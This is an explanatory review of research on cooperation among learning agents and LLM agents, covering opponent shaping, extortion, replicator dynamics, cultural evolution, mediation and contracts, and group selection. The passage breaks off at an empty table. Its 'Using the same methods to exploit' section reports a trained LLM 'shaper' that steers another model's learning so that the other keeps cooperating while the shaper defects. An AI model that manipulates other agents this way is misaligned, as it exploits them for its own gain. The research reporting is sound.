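The comparison isn't quite even, since the aligned agent had trained on this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. It still shows that a small model trained to reciprocate can be harder to exploit than a much larger one without that training. The test doesn't show whether the aligned agent would keep reciprocating if trained further on its own reward.

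### Cooperation through extortion

Another line of work gets cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning by changing who the agents train against. It relies on extortion, in which an agent rewards its partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile and keeps most of the gains.

Suppose again that an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 2, so that each gets 1 point per round from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. An extorter cooperates in three quarters of the rounds that follow its partner's cooperation and never after its partner's defection. A partner that always cooperates then averages 0.5 points per round, more than the 0 it would get by always defecting. The extorter averages 1.25, more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

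If two extorters meet, neither has a partner that gives in, but each faces a partner whose reciprocity is 0.75, above the one half that makes cooperation worthwhile. Each agent can therefore increase its own reward by cooperating more, and the two can move towards full cooperation.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained independent learners and "learning-aware" agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learning-aware agents played many games in a row while their partners updated their policies, and were rewarded for the whole series. They learned to extort the independent learners, but when two extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

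Groups of only learning-aware agents got stuck in mutual defection. Without short-sighted independent learners in the group, they never observed that their behaviour could change how a partner learned. Mixed groups did reach cooperation, so cooperation depended on including independent learners.

The same reasoning explains why Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few of their partner's learning steps ahead but not when they looked many steps ahead. With a long look-ahead, each agent in effect plans against a partner that has had time to give in to extortion. Both then try to extort each other, and neither adjusts to the other's attempt.

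### Training against a varied mix of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that the separate kinds of learner aren't necessary. Their agents were small neural networks that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the extortion example, and could see the game's full history. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, which cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities that depended only on the result of the previous round.

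The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. They had to work this out during the game, because the best reply to a random strategy depends on what that strategy is. This is in-context learning, in which an agent changes its behaviour in response to what it has seen while its parameters stay the same.

Agents trained in this mix learned to cooperate with each other. One training method was advantage actor-critic, a standard policy-gradient method. The other trained a network to predict the whole course of a game and then favoured actions that led to higher payoffs in simulated continuations. Neither method gave an agent access to its partner's rewards or parameters.

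Weis and colleagues then separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy and move to the best reply within a single game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to push it into unfair cooperation.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, and the parameter updates then made this lasting.

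In the full mix, the same agents go through all of these steps at once. They adapt quickly during a game, which makes them open to extortion, and they learn to extort others through slower updates to their parameters.

Two control experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers told each agent at the start of the game who its partner was, including all the probabilities if the partner played a fixed strategy. In the second, they removed the fixed strategies, so that agents trained only against another learner. Both changes led to mutual defection. Agents that know their partner in advance don't need to adapt during the game, and others can't extort an agent that doesn't adapt. The second control is slightly harder to interpret for the prediction-based method, because the researchers also replaced its initial training data with random moves.

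Cooperation was less reliable with the standard policy gradient. Pairs of extorters trained against each other with that method first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

Weis and colleagues suggest that training with varied partners could be a scalable way to make language models cooperate, because these models already learn in context, but they tested only small networks on one two-player game. Not every kind of variety works, since the control agents of Piche and colleagues became greedy despite practising against earlier versions of themselves. Those earlier versions were probably too similar to each other for an agent to gain much from identifying its partner, whereas random strategies include some that punish defection and some that don't. Adding random strategies to language-model training would directly test this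 explanation.

### More than two agents

Most of these experiments involve two players, so it is obvious whom to punish. Advantage Alignment handles larger groups by adding a term for each of the other agents, but every term uses the same sum of the agent's own past advantages. In the four-agent game, a single defector lowers the other three agents' payoffs from 2 to 1.5. If that makes their sums negative, the method gives them credit for hurting everyone, including each other.

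There is some evidence that training agents to shape each other's learning can work in groups. Duque and colleagues trained agents for Commons Harvest, a seven-player apple-harvesting game from Melting Pot, and tested five copies of the trained agent alongside two greedy bots. The trained agents scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an agent trained for a long time to exploit others. The best standard method scored 0.94. But 1.63 is the score of the best of ten training runs, as the Melting Pot contest rules allow, so a typical run may do worse.

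*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) simulates climate investment with up to ten companies and ten investors. Companies decide how much to spend on lowering a climate risk they all face, and investors decide which companies to fund. The researchers made the companies' climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise selfish and collective interests hardly conflicted. Total wealth stayed high as the number of agents grew. All the companies shared one set of parameters, and so did all the investors, so this isn't evidence about twenty separately trained agents.

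The climate study also suggests why Advantage Alignment tends to find cooperation. Early in training, an agent's estimates of future reward lag behind its improving play, so its results are usually better than expected. The past sum is then positive on average, and the extra term favours helping others, much as a shared reward would. The bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have kept the agents out of mutual defection. Language-model training probably benefits less from this bias, because Piche and colleagues replaced the learned estimates with comparisons between games.

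In larger groups, agents may need to keep track of individuals. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that learn to judge others from direct experience and gossip. In a ten-agent game where cooperating means giving up some reward to help another agent, these agents did considerably better than those trained with LOLA or another opponent-shaping method.

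### Access to the partner's rewards

Advantage Alignment uses the partner's advantages during training, so whoever trains one agent has to know how well the other is doing. Piche and colleagues point out that the finished agent doesn't need this information, because it responds only to what it sees in the game. This answers the concern well if one developer trains all the agents, but less well if competing companies train them, since a company may not want to reveal its agent's rewards.

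Other methods rely on the partner's visible behaviour. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) trains an agent with a learned model of its opponent and leaves the rewards unchanged. Weis and colleagues' agents see only the moves and their own payoffs, so they don't need the partner's rewards at all. So far, though, the main evidence of robust cooperation in language models comes from the method that does need them.

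### Using the same methods to exploit

An agent that can steer another's learning towards cooperation may also be able to steer it towards being exploited. Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with a method called ShapeLLM. They trained two copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one as an independent learner and the other as a "shaper". The independent learner updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after every five games and was rewarded for its total across them, so it could benefit from changing what its opponent learned. It also saw a running count of past outcomes but had no access to the opponent's parameters.

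In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two independent learners ended up with 1 point each per round, the payoff for mutual defection. When one was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 points and its opponent 0.10. The opponent cooperated almost every time with an agent that almost always defected, although it could have earned about 1 point by defecting. One likely reason is that it had come to defect too rarely to discover this. Shapers did just as well against opponents that started out cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

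Shapers produced better results for both sides in other games. In a repeated stag hunt, independent learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its opponent averaged 3.96 each. The shaper's reward did not need to change, because in that game it earns most when both cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper earns most by exploiting its opponent, so Segura and colleagues got mutual cooperation only by changing the shaper's payoffs to make that its best outcome. When they instead rewarded it with the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to the shaper cooperating and its opponent defecting.

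These experiments used one small model, and the agents could choose between only two actions. The opponent was an independent learner that saw only the previous round's moves, so it had few defences. Work by Meulemans and colleagues suggests that exploitation is less stable when both sides try to shape each other, because mutual extortion tends to turn into cooperation. The frozen Advantage Alignment agent also resisted a partner that trained against it, but that partner was an ordinary learner rather than a shaper.

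The agents trained by Weis and colleagues may be more vulnerable to extortion, because the adaptability that leads them to cooperate also makes it possible to extort them. In the extortion step, the new agent trained against one that had practised only with fixed strategies, so it is unclear how much a new extorter could take from the finished, cooperative agents.

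## Copying and replacing agents by individual success

Selection can make a population less cooperative without any agent learning anything, because it changes how many agents of each kind there are. Reinforcement learning instead changes what each agent does.

### How successful strategies spread

In replicator dynamics, the standard model of this process, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less:

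$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here xᵢ is the share of agents using strategy i, fᵢ is their average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff for the whole population. The dot means rate of change. When generations are separate, a common version multiplies each share by fᵢ / f̄ once per generation.

Suppose a large population plays the four-agent game in random groups. A share x of the agents always cooperates and the rest always defect. An agent has 3x cooperators among its three groupmates on average, so a cooperator earns (1 + 3x)/2 and a defector earns 1 + 3x/2. If half the agents cooperate, cooperators earn 1.25, defectors earn 1.75 and the average is 1.5. After one generation the cooperators' share is 0.5 × 1.25 / 1.5, or about 42%. Over the next three generations it falls to 33%, 25% and 17%. The average payoff is 1 + x, so it falls from 1.5 to 1.17 over the four generations.

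A defector is 1 ahead of the cooperators in its own group, but only 0.5 ahead on average across many random groups, because a cooperator always gets back part of its own contribution.

Copying can also spread defection in a population where training would hardly change anything. A learner that cooperates 99% of the time rarely tries defecting, so its policy changes very slowly. But if 1% of a population always defects, those agents earn about 2.49 against an average of 1.99, so their share grows by a quarter in the first generation. They are the majority after 19 generations. Copying can't produce a strategy that nobody uses, so it needs a defector to start with.

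Replicator dynamics assumes a very large population in which shares follow average payoffs exactly. Real users are more likely to compare themselves with one other person at a time. The pairwise imitation rule, also called the Fermi rule, describes this. Agent i picks another agent j at random and adopts its strategy with probability

$$p_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

where the π terms are the two agents' payoffs and β is the strength of selection. When β is zero, agents copy each other half the time regardless of payoffs. When β is large, they almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less.

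With β = 1, a cooperator that compares itself with a defector earning 0.5 more switches 62% of the time, while the defector in the reverse comparison switches 38% of the time. If half the population cooperates, a quarter of all agents are cooperators comparing themselves with a defector, and another quarter are defectors comparing themselves with a cooperator. One round of comparisons therefore lowers the cooperators' share by 0.25 × (0.62 − 0.38), from 50% to about 44%.

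When agents copy whoever earns more, a penalty for defecting can make cooperation spread instead of defection. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* uses the same rule in a game with a shared resource. Simulated agents copy three things from higher earners: how hard they harvest, how often they check on others, and how much harvesting they consider acceptable. They can also give up some of their earnings to punish anyone who takes more than the group's limit. In a test with simple rule-based agents, cooperation faded after the researchers switched punishment off in round 15.

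### Ten generations of the donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an early experiment with language models, found that selection on individuals could raise cooperation as well as lower it. Twelve agents play the donor game, starting with 10 units each. Every round pairs them at random. One agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. The roles then alternate. The agents would average 30,720 units after 12 rounds if every donor gave everything, and would still have 10 each if nobody gave anything.

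No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't repay a donor directly. But donors see a short record of what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. Generous agents can therefore earn more if strangers reward their record, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity.

Vallinder and Hughes kept the six richest agents after each game and replaced the others with six new ones. Each new agent saw the survivors' strategies and scores and was prompted to modify this advice into its own strategy. The researchers ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models, and all agents in a run used the same model.

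| Model | What happened over ten generations |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Resources rose substantially in three of five runs |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable trend, and several runs rose and then crashed |
| GPT-4o | Resources fell in all five runs, from an already low level |

The successful Claude runs started out slightly more generous. Their first generations gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold of initial generosity below which a society inevitably ends in mutual defection, although five runs are too few to establish one.

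The written strategies changed too. One Claude strategy from the first generation opened with a donation of 40%. One from the tenth opened with 62% and gave less to partners who had been stingy. The corresponding GPT-4o strategies opened with 20% in the first generation and 6% in the tenth.

In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Claude groups earned more on average with this option, though they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini groups punished in 14% of encounters and earned much less.

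### Selection or biased rewriting

Developers have since replaced all three models, so the experiment now matters mostly for its design, which does not separate the effects of selection and rewriting. New agents rewrote the survivors' strategies instead of copying them exactly, so agents built on a model that tends to make strategies kinder when rewriting them would become more cooperative even if selection had no effect.

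Suppose the survivors give 50% on average, and each new agent raises that by 4 points when it writes its own version. The population's average rises by 2 points per generation, even if survival is random, and reaches 68% by the tenth generation. The Price equation would separate the effect of this rewriting from the effect of selection.

Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility themselves. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. There was also some sign of selection, since increasingly generous agents survived in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run. To separate the two effects properly, the researchers would have had to test new agents against a fixed background population, which they left for later work.

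In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) repeated the objection and controlled for it in a different experiment. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before each task), answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free but each output token (roughly a short word or part of one) cost 1 unit.

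When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts learned what the market rewarded or got any feedback, so neither could plan for the market's rules.

To break even, agents had to be right more than 80% of the time in the accuracy market and use fewer than 100 tokens in the token market. At the start they were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens, so the average agent lost more than 200 units a round in either market.

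A third, neutral condition had no payments. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, about half as much as in the accuracy market. With ten runs per condition, this rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it could be due to chance. But without the neutral condition, selection would have seemed to cause the whole improvement in the accuracy market. Compared with the neutral condition, selection clearly raised accuracy in the accuracy market and lowered both accuracy and token use in the token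 market. Selection may not have caused the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

The agents in the token market became less accurate, although nothing rewarded wrong answers. Short answers cost less, and models make more mistakes when they do less reasoning. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Cooperation might also change as a side effect if cooperative agents cost more to run. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because its agents never interacted and had no way to cooperate.

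The same control would work for the donor game. If the researchers chose the six survivors at random and Claude's donations still rose, biased rewriting would be enough to explain the result. Without that control, the experiment shows that cooperation can rise in a population under individual selection, but not that selection caused the rise.

### Copying among hundreds of users

In the cultural-evolution experiment by Willis and colleagues, agents switch between fixed sets of strategies, so rewriting can't bias the result. The strategies are programs that the three models wrote in advance under "Collective" and "Selfish" instructions. The population is 512 simulated users, each with a model and one of the two attitudes.

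In each generation, users play 20-round games in random groups until everyone has played four games. They then apply the imitation rule with β = 1. A user can see another user's model, attitude and earnings, but not their program. Anyone who switches gets a random program from the matching set. A user's model and attitude also each have a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the last 100 generations.

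| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the public goods game, full cooperation would give each user 2 points a round. An efficiency of 65% means an average of 1.65 points, and 4% means 1.04. In the collective risk game, total defection in a group of 64 gives an efficiency of about 24%, because the worst outcome is to fall one contributor short of the threshold. With efficiencies of 4% and 23%, large groups therefore ended up close to total defection in both games.

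Weak selection was enough to do this. The rule used payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1, so in the four-agent game a user who always defects scores 0.25 more than one who always cooperates. The cooperator then copies the defector 56% of the time, compared with 50% if payoffs had no effect. This small bias adds up over 2,000 generations.

Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some of them, by chance, consist entirely of Collective programs and earn enough for others to copy them.

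Efficiency in the public goods game was lower under stronger selection. In groups of 4, it was 71% with a selection strength of β = 0.25 and 49% with β = 4. In groups of 64, it was 19% and 1%. Letting each user play 16 games per generation instead of four made almost no difference.

Whether users choose a selfish or a collective instruction is not always a good guide to how their programs behave. In the shared-stock game with groups of 4, raising β to 4 cut the Collective share from 56% to 12%, but efficiency rose slightly, to 94%. At that point 87% of users had Gemini's Selfish programs, which manage the stock well in small groups.

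The model assumes that users can see each other's results and switch freely, and it leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. It provides better evidence of where copying leads than of how fast a real population would get there.

### Selection in pairs

Results are more favourable when agents meet in pairs, because each can direct its response at its one partner. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using three prompt styles for each model. The strategies competed in populations of 12 under a Moran process. At each step, one agent reproduces, with a probability that depends on its payoff, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. A run ends when every agent has the same attitude.

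When the three attitudes were equally common at the start, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral one won most often in the other two, and aggressive strategies took over in at most 27% of runs. The cooperative programs did well because they stopped cooperating with aggressors. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs averaged 1.08 points a round against its cooperative ones, while the cooperative programs earned 3 points a round with each other.

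Cooperative agents could win even when they started as a minority. When eight of 12 agents start out aggressive, aggression should win two thirds of the time if payoffs make no difference. With GPT-5.4 Mini's basic strategies, it won 22% of the time. At the starting mix, a cooperative agent earned about 1.58 a round and an aggressive one about 1.04, because the few cooperators did well with each other and with the neutral agents.

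Two changes weakened this advantage. The first was giving each move a 10% chance of flipping by accident, which made aggressive takeovers more common in all 12 balanced populations. In populations with an aggressive majority and accidental moves, aggression won between 52% and 77% of runs. The second was prompting Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and revise its first attempt, which led it to write stronger aggressive strategies. Their average payoff rose from 61% to 91% of what cooperative strategies earned, and in populations with an aggressive majority but no accidental moves, they won 59% of runs instead of 12%.

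### Changing what defection earns

The public goods game played once by strangers gives copying only one direction to go, so several groups have looked for rules that change what defection pays. Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of rule in CoopEval, using four social dilemmas in which all of their six models except GPT-4o had almost always defected when they met only once. Each rule leaves the original actions available and creates no extra payoff. Applied to the four-agent game, they work like this:

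- Repetition. If there is an 80% chance of another round and the others stop cooperating after any defection, a defector expects 6.5 points in total and a cooperator expects 10.
- Reputation. Agents change partners every round but can see what their new partners did before. The loss from defecting is the same as with repetition if strangers respond to the record in the same way.
- Mediation. Agents can hand their move to a mediator whose rule is public. One such rule is to cooperate for everyone if all four delegate, and otherwise to defect for those who did. An agent that refuses so that it can defect then faces three defectors and gets 1 instead of 2.
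- Contracts. Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose each cooperator collects 0.2 from every other member. Cooperating brings in 0.6 and costs 0.5, so it pays 0.1 more than defecting whatever the others do. If all four cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 2.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these rules, though for repetition and reputation another round must be likely enough. Defection by everyone is also still an equilibrium, which for contracts includes refusing to sign, so the proof doesn't show which outcome real agents will reach.

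In the experiments with repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. In those with mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the mediators or contracts themselves and voted on which one to use.

Tewolde and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to simulate users moving to the models that earned more. All six models started with equal shares. In each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grew or shrank according to its payoff against the current mix. The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

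| Rule | Score with all six models equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The same selection procedure made cooperation almost universal with repetition, mediation or contracts, but slightly rarer without any of these rules. Selection had the largest effect under repetition, particularly in the public goods game, where the score rose from 0.33 to 0.99.

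GPT-4o's decline under selection reduced cooperation in one setting and helped it in another. GPT-4o earned the least of the six models without any rule, and also under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without a rule, it did poorly because it often cooperated with models that defected, so its decline removed some of the remaining cooperation. Under mediation, it did poorly because it did not reliably delegate, and its decline removed an obstacle to cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where it recognised the best action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

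Reputation worked worst. It was left out of the simulation because partners change every round, so there are no fixed match-ups from which to calculate each model's payoff. The longer chain of records should help in theory, because it lets agents tell someone who defected to punish a free-rider from someone who simply free-rode, but it lowered the score. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so a good record did not help. In the public goods game, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode at least half the time in the first round, before there was any record to judge.

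### When cooperators out-earn defectors

Cooperation survives copying if cooperators earn more than defectors in the current population. The rules in CoopEval differ in how many cooperators the population needs for them to earn more.

For repetition, suppose that some agents always defect and the others cooperate until anyone in their group defects. There is again an 80% chance of another round. In a group made up entirely of these conditional cooperators, each gains 3.5 by not defecting, the difference between 10 and 6.5. In any mixed group, a conditional cooperator earns 0.5 less than a defector would in its place, because it contributes once before it stops. If x is the share of conditional cooperators and groups form at random, an agent's three groupmates are all conditional cooperators with probability x³. Cooperating pays more on average when

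$$3.5\,x^3 - 0.5\,(1 - x^3) > 0$$

which means that x has to be above one half (or about 98% in groups of 64). Below that share, copying spreads defection even though the game repeats. The strategies that language models write are often more forgiving than this one, so the exact threshold will differ, but a population that starts too far into defection can't rely on repetition to get out.

Mediation doesn't have this threshold. In a mixed group, agents that delegate to the mediator described above get 1, as do agents that refuse and defect. When all four agents delegate, each gets 2. Delegating never earns less than refusing, so copying favours it from any starting share. A contract also favours cooperation from any starting share once it is in force, but every agent has to accept it first. Getting everyone to accept was rarely the obstacle in CoopEval. In most combinations of rule and game,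 between 70% and 90% of votes included at least one proposal that every agent approved, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

One limitation of the near-perfect scores after selection is that the simulation only changed how common the six models were, so no new strategies could appear. Tewolde and colleagues had instructed the models to earn as much as they could but had not trained them to exploit these particular rules. The simulation also left out the random drift that, in García and van Veelen's account, makes cooperative populations vulnerable to defectors. Willis and colleagues included chance and random changes, but their agents had no mediator, contract or individual record. Combining the two designs would be a much harder test for the rules that did well here.

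Each rule also needs something that an open population of agents may not have. Reputation requires identities that last from one meeting to the next, contracts require enforceable payments, and mediation requires a third party that everyone trusts to follow its published rule. Anonymous assistants that share an online service have none of these unless its operator provides them. The operator could act as the mediator by offering to schedule requests for any assistant that agrees. To match the mediator in the four-agent game, it would also have to stop holding back the others' requests as soon as one assistant refused to join. That could be hard to do when hundreds of assistants use the service and a few always refuse.

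## Selecting whole groups

In the four-agent game, copying the highest-scoring member of a mixed group always means copying a defector. Group selection instead copies or discards whole groups according to their joint results. A defector that outscores its groupmates then gains nothing if it lowers its group's total below those of other groups. Selection often continues within groups as well, and cooperation survives only if selection between groups has the stronger effect.

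### Measuring both effects

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, puts the two effects in the same units. As Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, explains, it is only a way of dividing up the change in an average. Suppose agent i has a trait zᵢ, such as how often it cooperates, and leaves wᵢ copies of itself. The average of the trait changes by

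$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, so it measures selection. In the second term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies. Training would affect Δz, as would the biased rewriting suspected in the donor game.

The equation also applies to groups instead of agents. Then z is the share of cooperators in a group, w is the group's average payoff, and Δz is the change in that share inside the group. The covariance becomes a between-group term, and the other part becomes a within-group term.

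Suppose one group has three cooperators and one defector, another has one cooperator and three defectors, and every agent leaves copies in proportion to its payoff. The groups' average payoffs are 1.75 and 1.25, which are 0.25 above and below the overall average of 1.5. Their shares of cooperators are also 0.25 above and below the overall share of 0.5. The product of the two deviations is 0.0625 in each group, so the covariance, which is the between-group term, is +0.0625.

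In the better group, the cooperators earn 4.5 of the 7 points, so their share falls from 75% to 64.3%. In the worse group, the cooperator earns 0.5 of the 5 points, so the share falls from 25% to 10%. Multiplying each fall by the group's average payoff gives −0.1875 for both groups, so their average, the within-group term, is also −0.1875. Adding the between-group term of 0.0625 gives −0.125. Dividing that by the overall average payoff of 1.5 gives a fall of 8.3 percentage points in the cooperators' overall share, from 50% to 41.7%.

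| Groups and rule | Between-group term | Within-group term | Average w | Cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cooperators and one; agents copied by payoff | +0.0625 | −0.1875 | 1.5 | 41.7% |
| Four cooperators and none; agents copied by payoff | +0.25 | 0 | 1.5 | 66.7% |
| Three cooperators and one; better group replaces the other | +0.25 | 0 | 1 | 75% |

In the second row, the same eight agents are sorted so that no cooperator shares a group with a defector. Nothing can therefore change inside the groups, and the cooperators' group earns twice as much as the other. In the last row, the stronger group leaves two copies and the weaker group leaves none, regardless of what their members earned individually. The defector in the stronger group has the highest payoff of all eight agents, but it leaves no more copies than its groupmates.

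These rows use two meanings of a group's success. *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups* (Powers, Penn and Watson, 2012) distinguishes models in which a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members from models in which it is the number of new groups it produces. An operator who copies whole teams uses the second meaning, which removes the within-group term by design.

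*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* argues that microbiologists often explain cooperation by pointing out that cooperative groups do better than selfish ones, and neglect selection within groups, which works against costly traits.

### Why small and sorted groups help

A group's average payoff in the four-agent game is 1 plus its share of cooperators, so the between-group term equals the variance of that share across groups. The within-group term is minus the average of p(1 − p), where p is a group's share of cooperators. If x is the share in the whole population, the two sizes always add up to x(1 − x). Write F for the fraction of this total that lies between groups. For a general multiplier k, the change in cooperation is then

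$$\Delta x = \frac{x(1-x)\,(kF - 1)}{\bar{w}}$$

Cooperation grows only if F is above 1/k, or 0.5 when k = 2. F is 1 in the fully sorted groups and 0.25 in the pair of groups where one has three cooperators and the other has one.

Groups of n agents drawn at random from a large population have an F of 1/n on average. The bracket is then k/n − 1, which is −0.5 for the four-agent game, equal to the gradient on an individual agent. Random groups whose members reproduce in proportion to their payoffs therefore add nothing to cooperation beyond what individual selection produces. For group selection to add anything, the agents have to be sorted, or selection between groups has to be harsher than the payoffs alone would make it.

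Harsher selection among groups raises cooperation much more when the groups are small, because small groups differ more from each other. Suppose half of a large population cooperates, the population is split into random groups, and an operator keeps the better half of the groups and copies them whole. With groups of four, the share of cooperators would rise from 50% to 69% in one step. With groups of 64, it would reach only 55%, because nearly all of the groups start close to 50%.

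Chance differences between groups can also matter when users copy each other individually. Willis and colleagues let each simulated user play only a few games per generation, because more games would average out the luck of landing in a good group. But this luck can't have had much influence, since their results barely changed when users played more.

Sorting is much easier with software than with animals. A developer can get an F of 1 by filling each team with copies of a single agent, but F stays at 1 only while the copies are identical. If each copy then learns from its own reward, the copies within a team become different and the within-group term returns.

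How long groups stay together also matters. Powers and colleagues study a cycle in which groups grow for several generations, then disperse into a common pool from which new groups form. If the groups stay together too long, defectors take over in all of them, and no differences remain for selection to act on. Suppose one group has nine cooperators out of ten and another has one, and agents leave copies in their own group in proportion to their payoffs, with k still at 2. The share of cooperators falls in both groups from the start. In the two groups combined, it rises from 50% to 55% and then 60%, because the cooperative group grows faster. By the fifth generation it is down to 38%, so the groups would have to mix earlier, such as after the second generation, to preserve the gain.

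Powers and colleagues found that group selection has a measurable effect over a much wider range of group sizes if cooperators and selfish agents can coexist within a group. Cooperators then never disappear, so random draws keep producing groups that differ. In their model, cooperators also benefit in absolute terms from cooperating, though they still do worse than their selfish groupmates. In the four-agent game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5, so cooperators need more help from group selection than they do in that model.

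### How many groups it takes

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, worked out when cooperation can win even though only individuals reproduce. Their model has m groups of up to n agents. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. The model repeats these steps:

1. One agent reproduces, with better-paid agents more likely to be chosen, and its copy joins the same group.
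2. If the group now has more than n members, usually one of them dies at random.
3. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, with its members divided at random, and another group disappears to keep the number of groups constant.

Groups of cooperators grow faster and therefore split more often. Cooperation has the advantage, in the sense that one cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than the reverse, if

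$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{n}{m-2}$$

which is close to 1 + n/m when there are many groups. The derivation assumes that payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction, that agents never move between groups, and that splits are so rare that every group has become all cooperators or all defectors before it splits.

In the four-agent game, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises each of the other three agents' payoffs by 0.5, so b/c is 3 and the condition requires at least five groups. For groups of 64 with k = 2, b/c is about 2.03, and the condition requires 65 groups, or 4,160 agents. For any group size with k = 2, the condition is equivalent to having more groups than agents per group.

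Step 3 removes a random group. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (Böttcher and Nagler, 2016) changes this step so that groups with low average fitness are more likely to disappear. The threshold drops to 1 + n/(2m − 3), so three groups would be enough in the four-agent game and 33 in the 64-agent game. Discarding weak groups as well as letting strong ones multiply therefore roughly halves the number of groups required.

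Migration between groups quickly erodes this advantage. With ten groups of ten agents, Böttcher and Nagler's threshold is about 1.59 without migration. It rises to 2.18 if a new copy is as likely to land in a different group as a full group is to split. In their simulations, a full group splits with a chance of one in a thousand, so one migrant per thousand copies would be enough to raise the threshold that far. The public goods game in groups of ten with k = 2 has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.25, just above the higher threshold.

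*The cancellation effect at the group level* finds that all the existing models of group selection, including Traulsen and Nowak's, also assume that every group competes equally with every other. If cooperative groups compete mostly with each other, for example because they serve the same customers, the success of one hurts another, and cooperation gains less.

### Hens, beetles and cress

The best-known experiment on the question used laying hens, which often peck their cage mates, sometimes fatally. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) describes a breeding programme that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed each family of hens with the same father in a shared cage, and selected or rejected the family as a whole. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments, each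 cage held nine birds.

| Measure (per year) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
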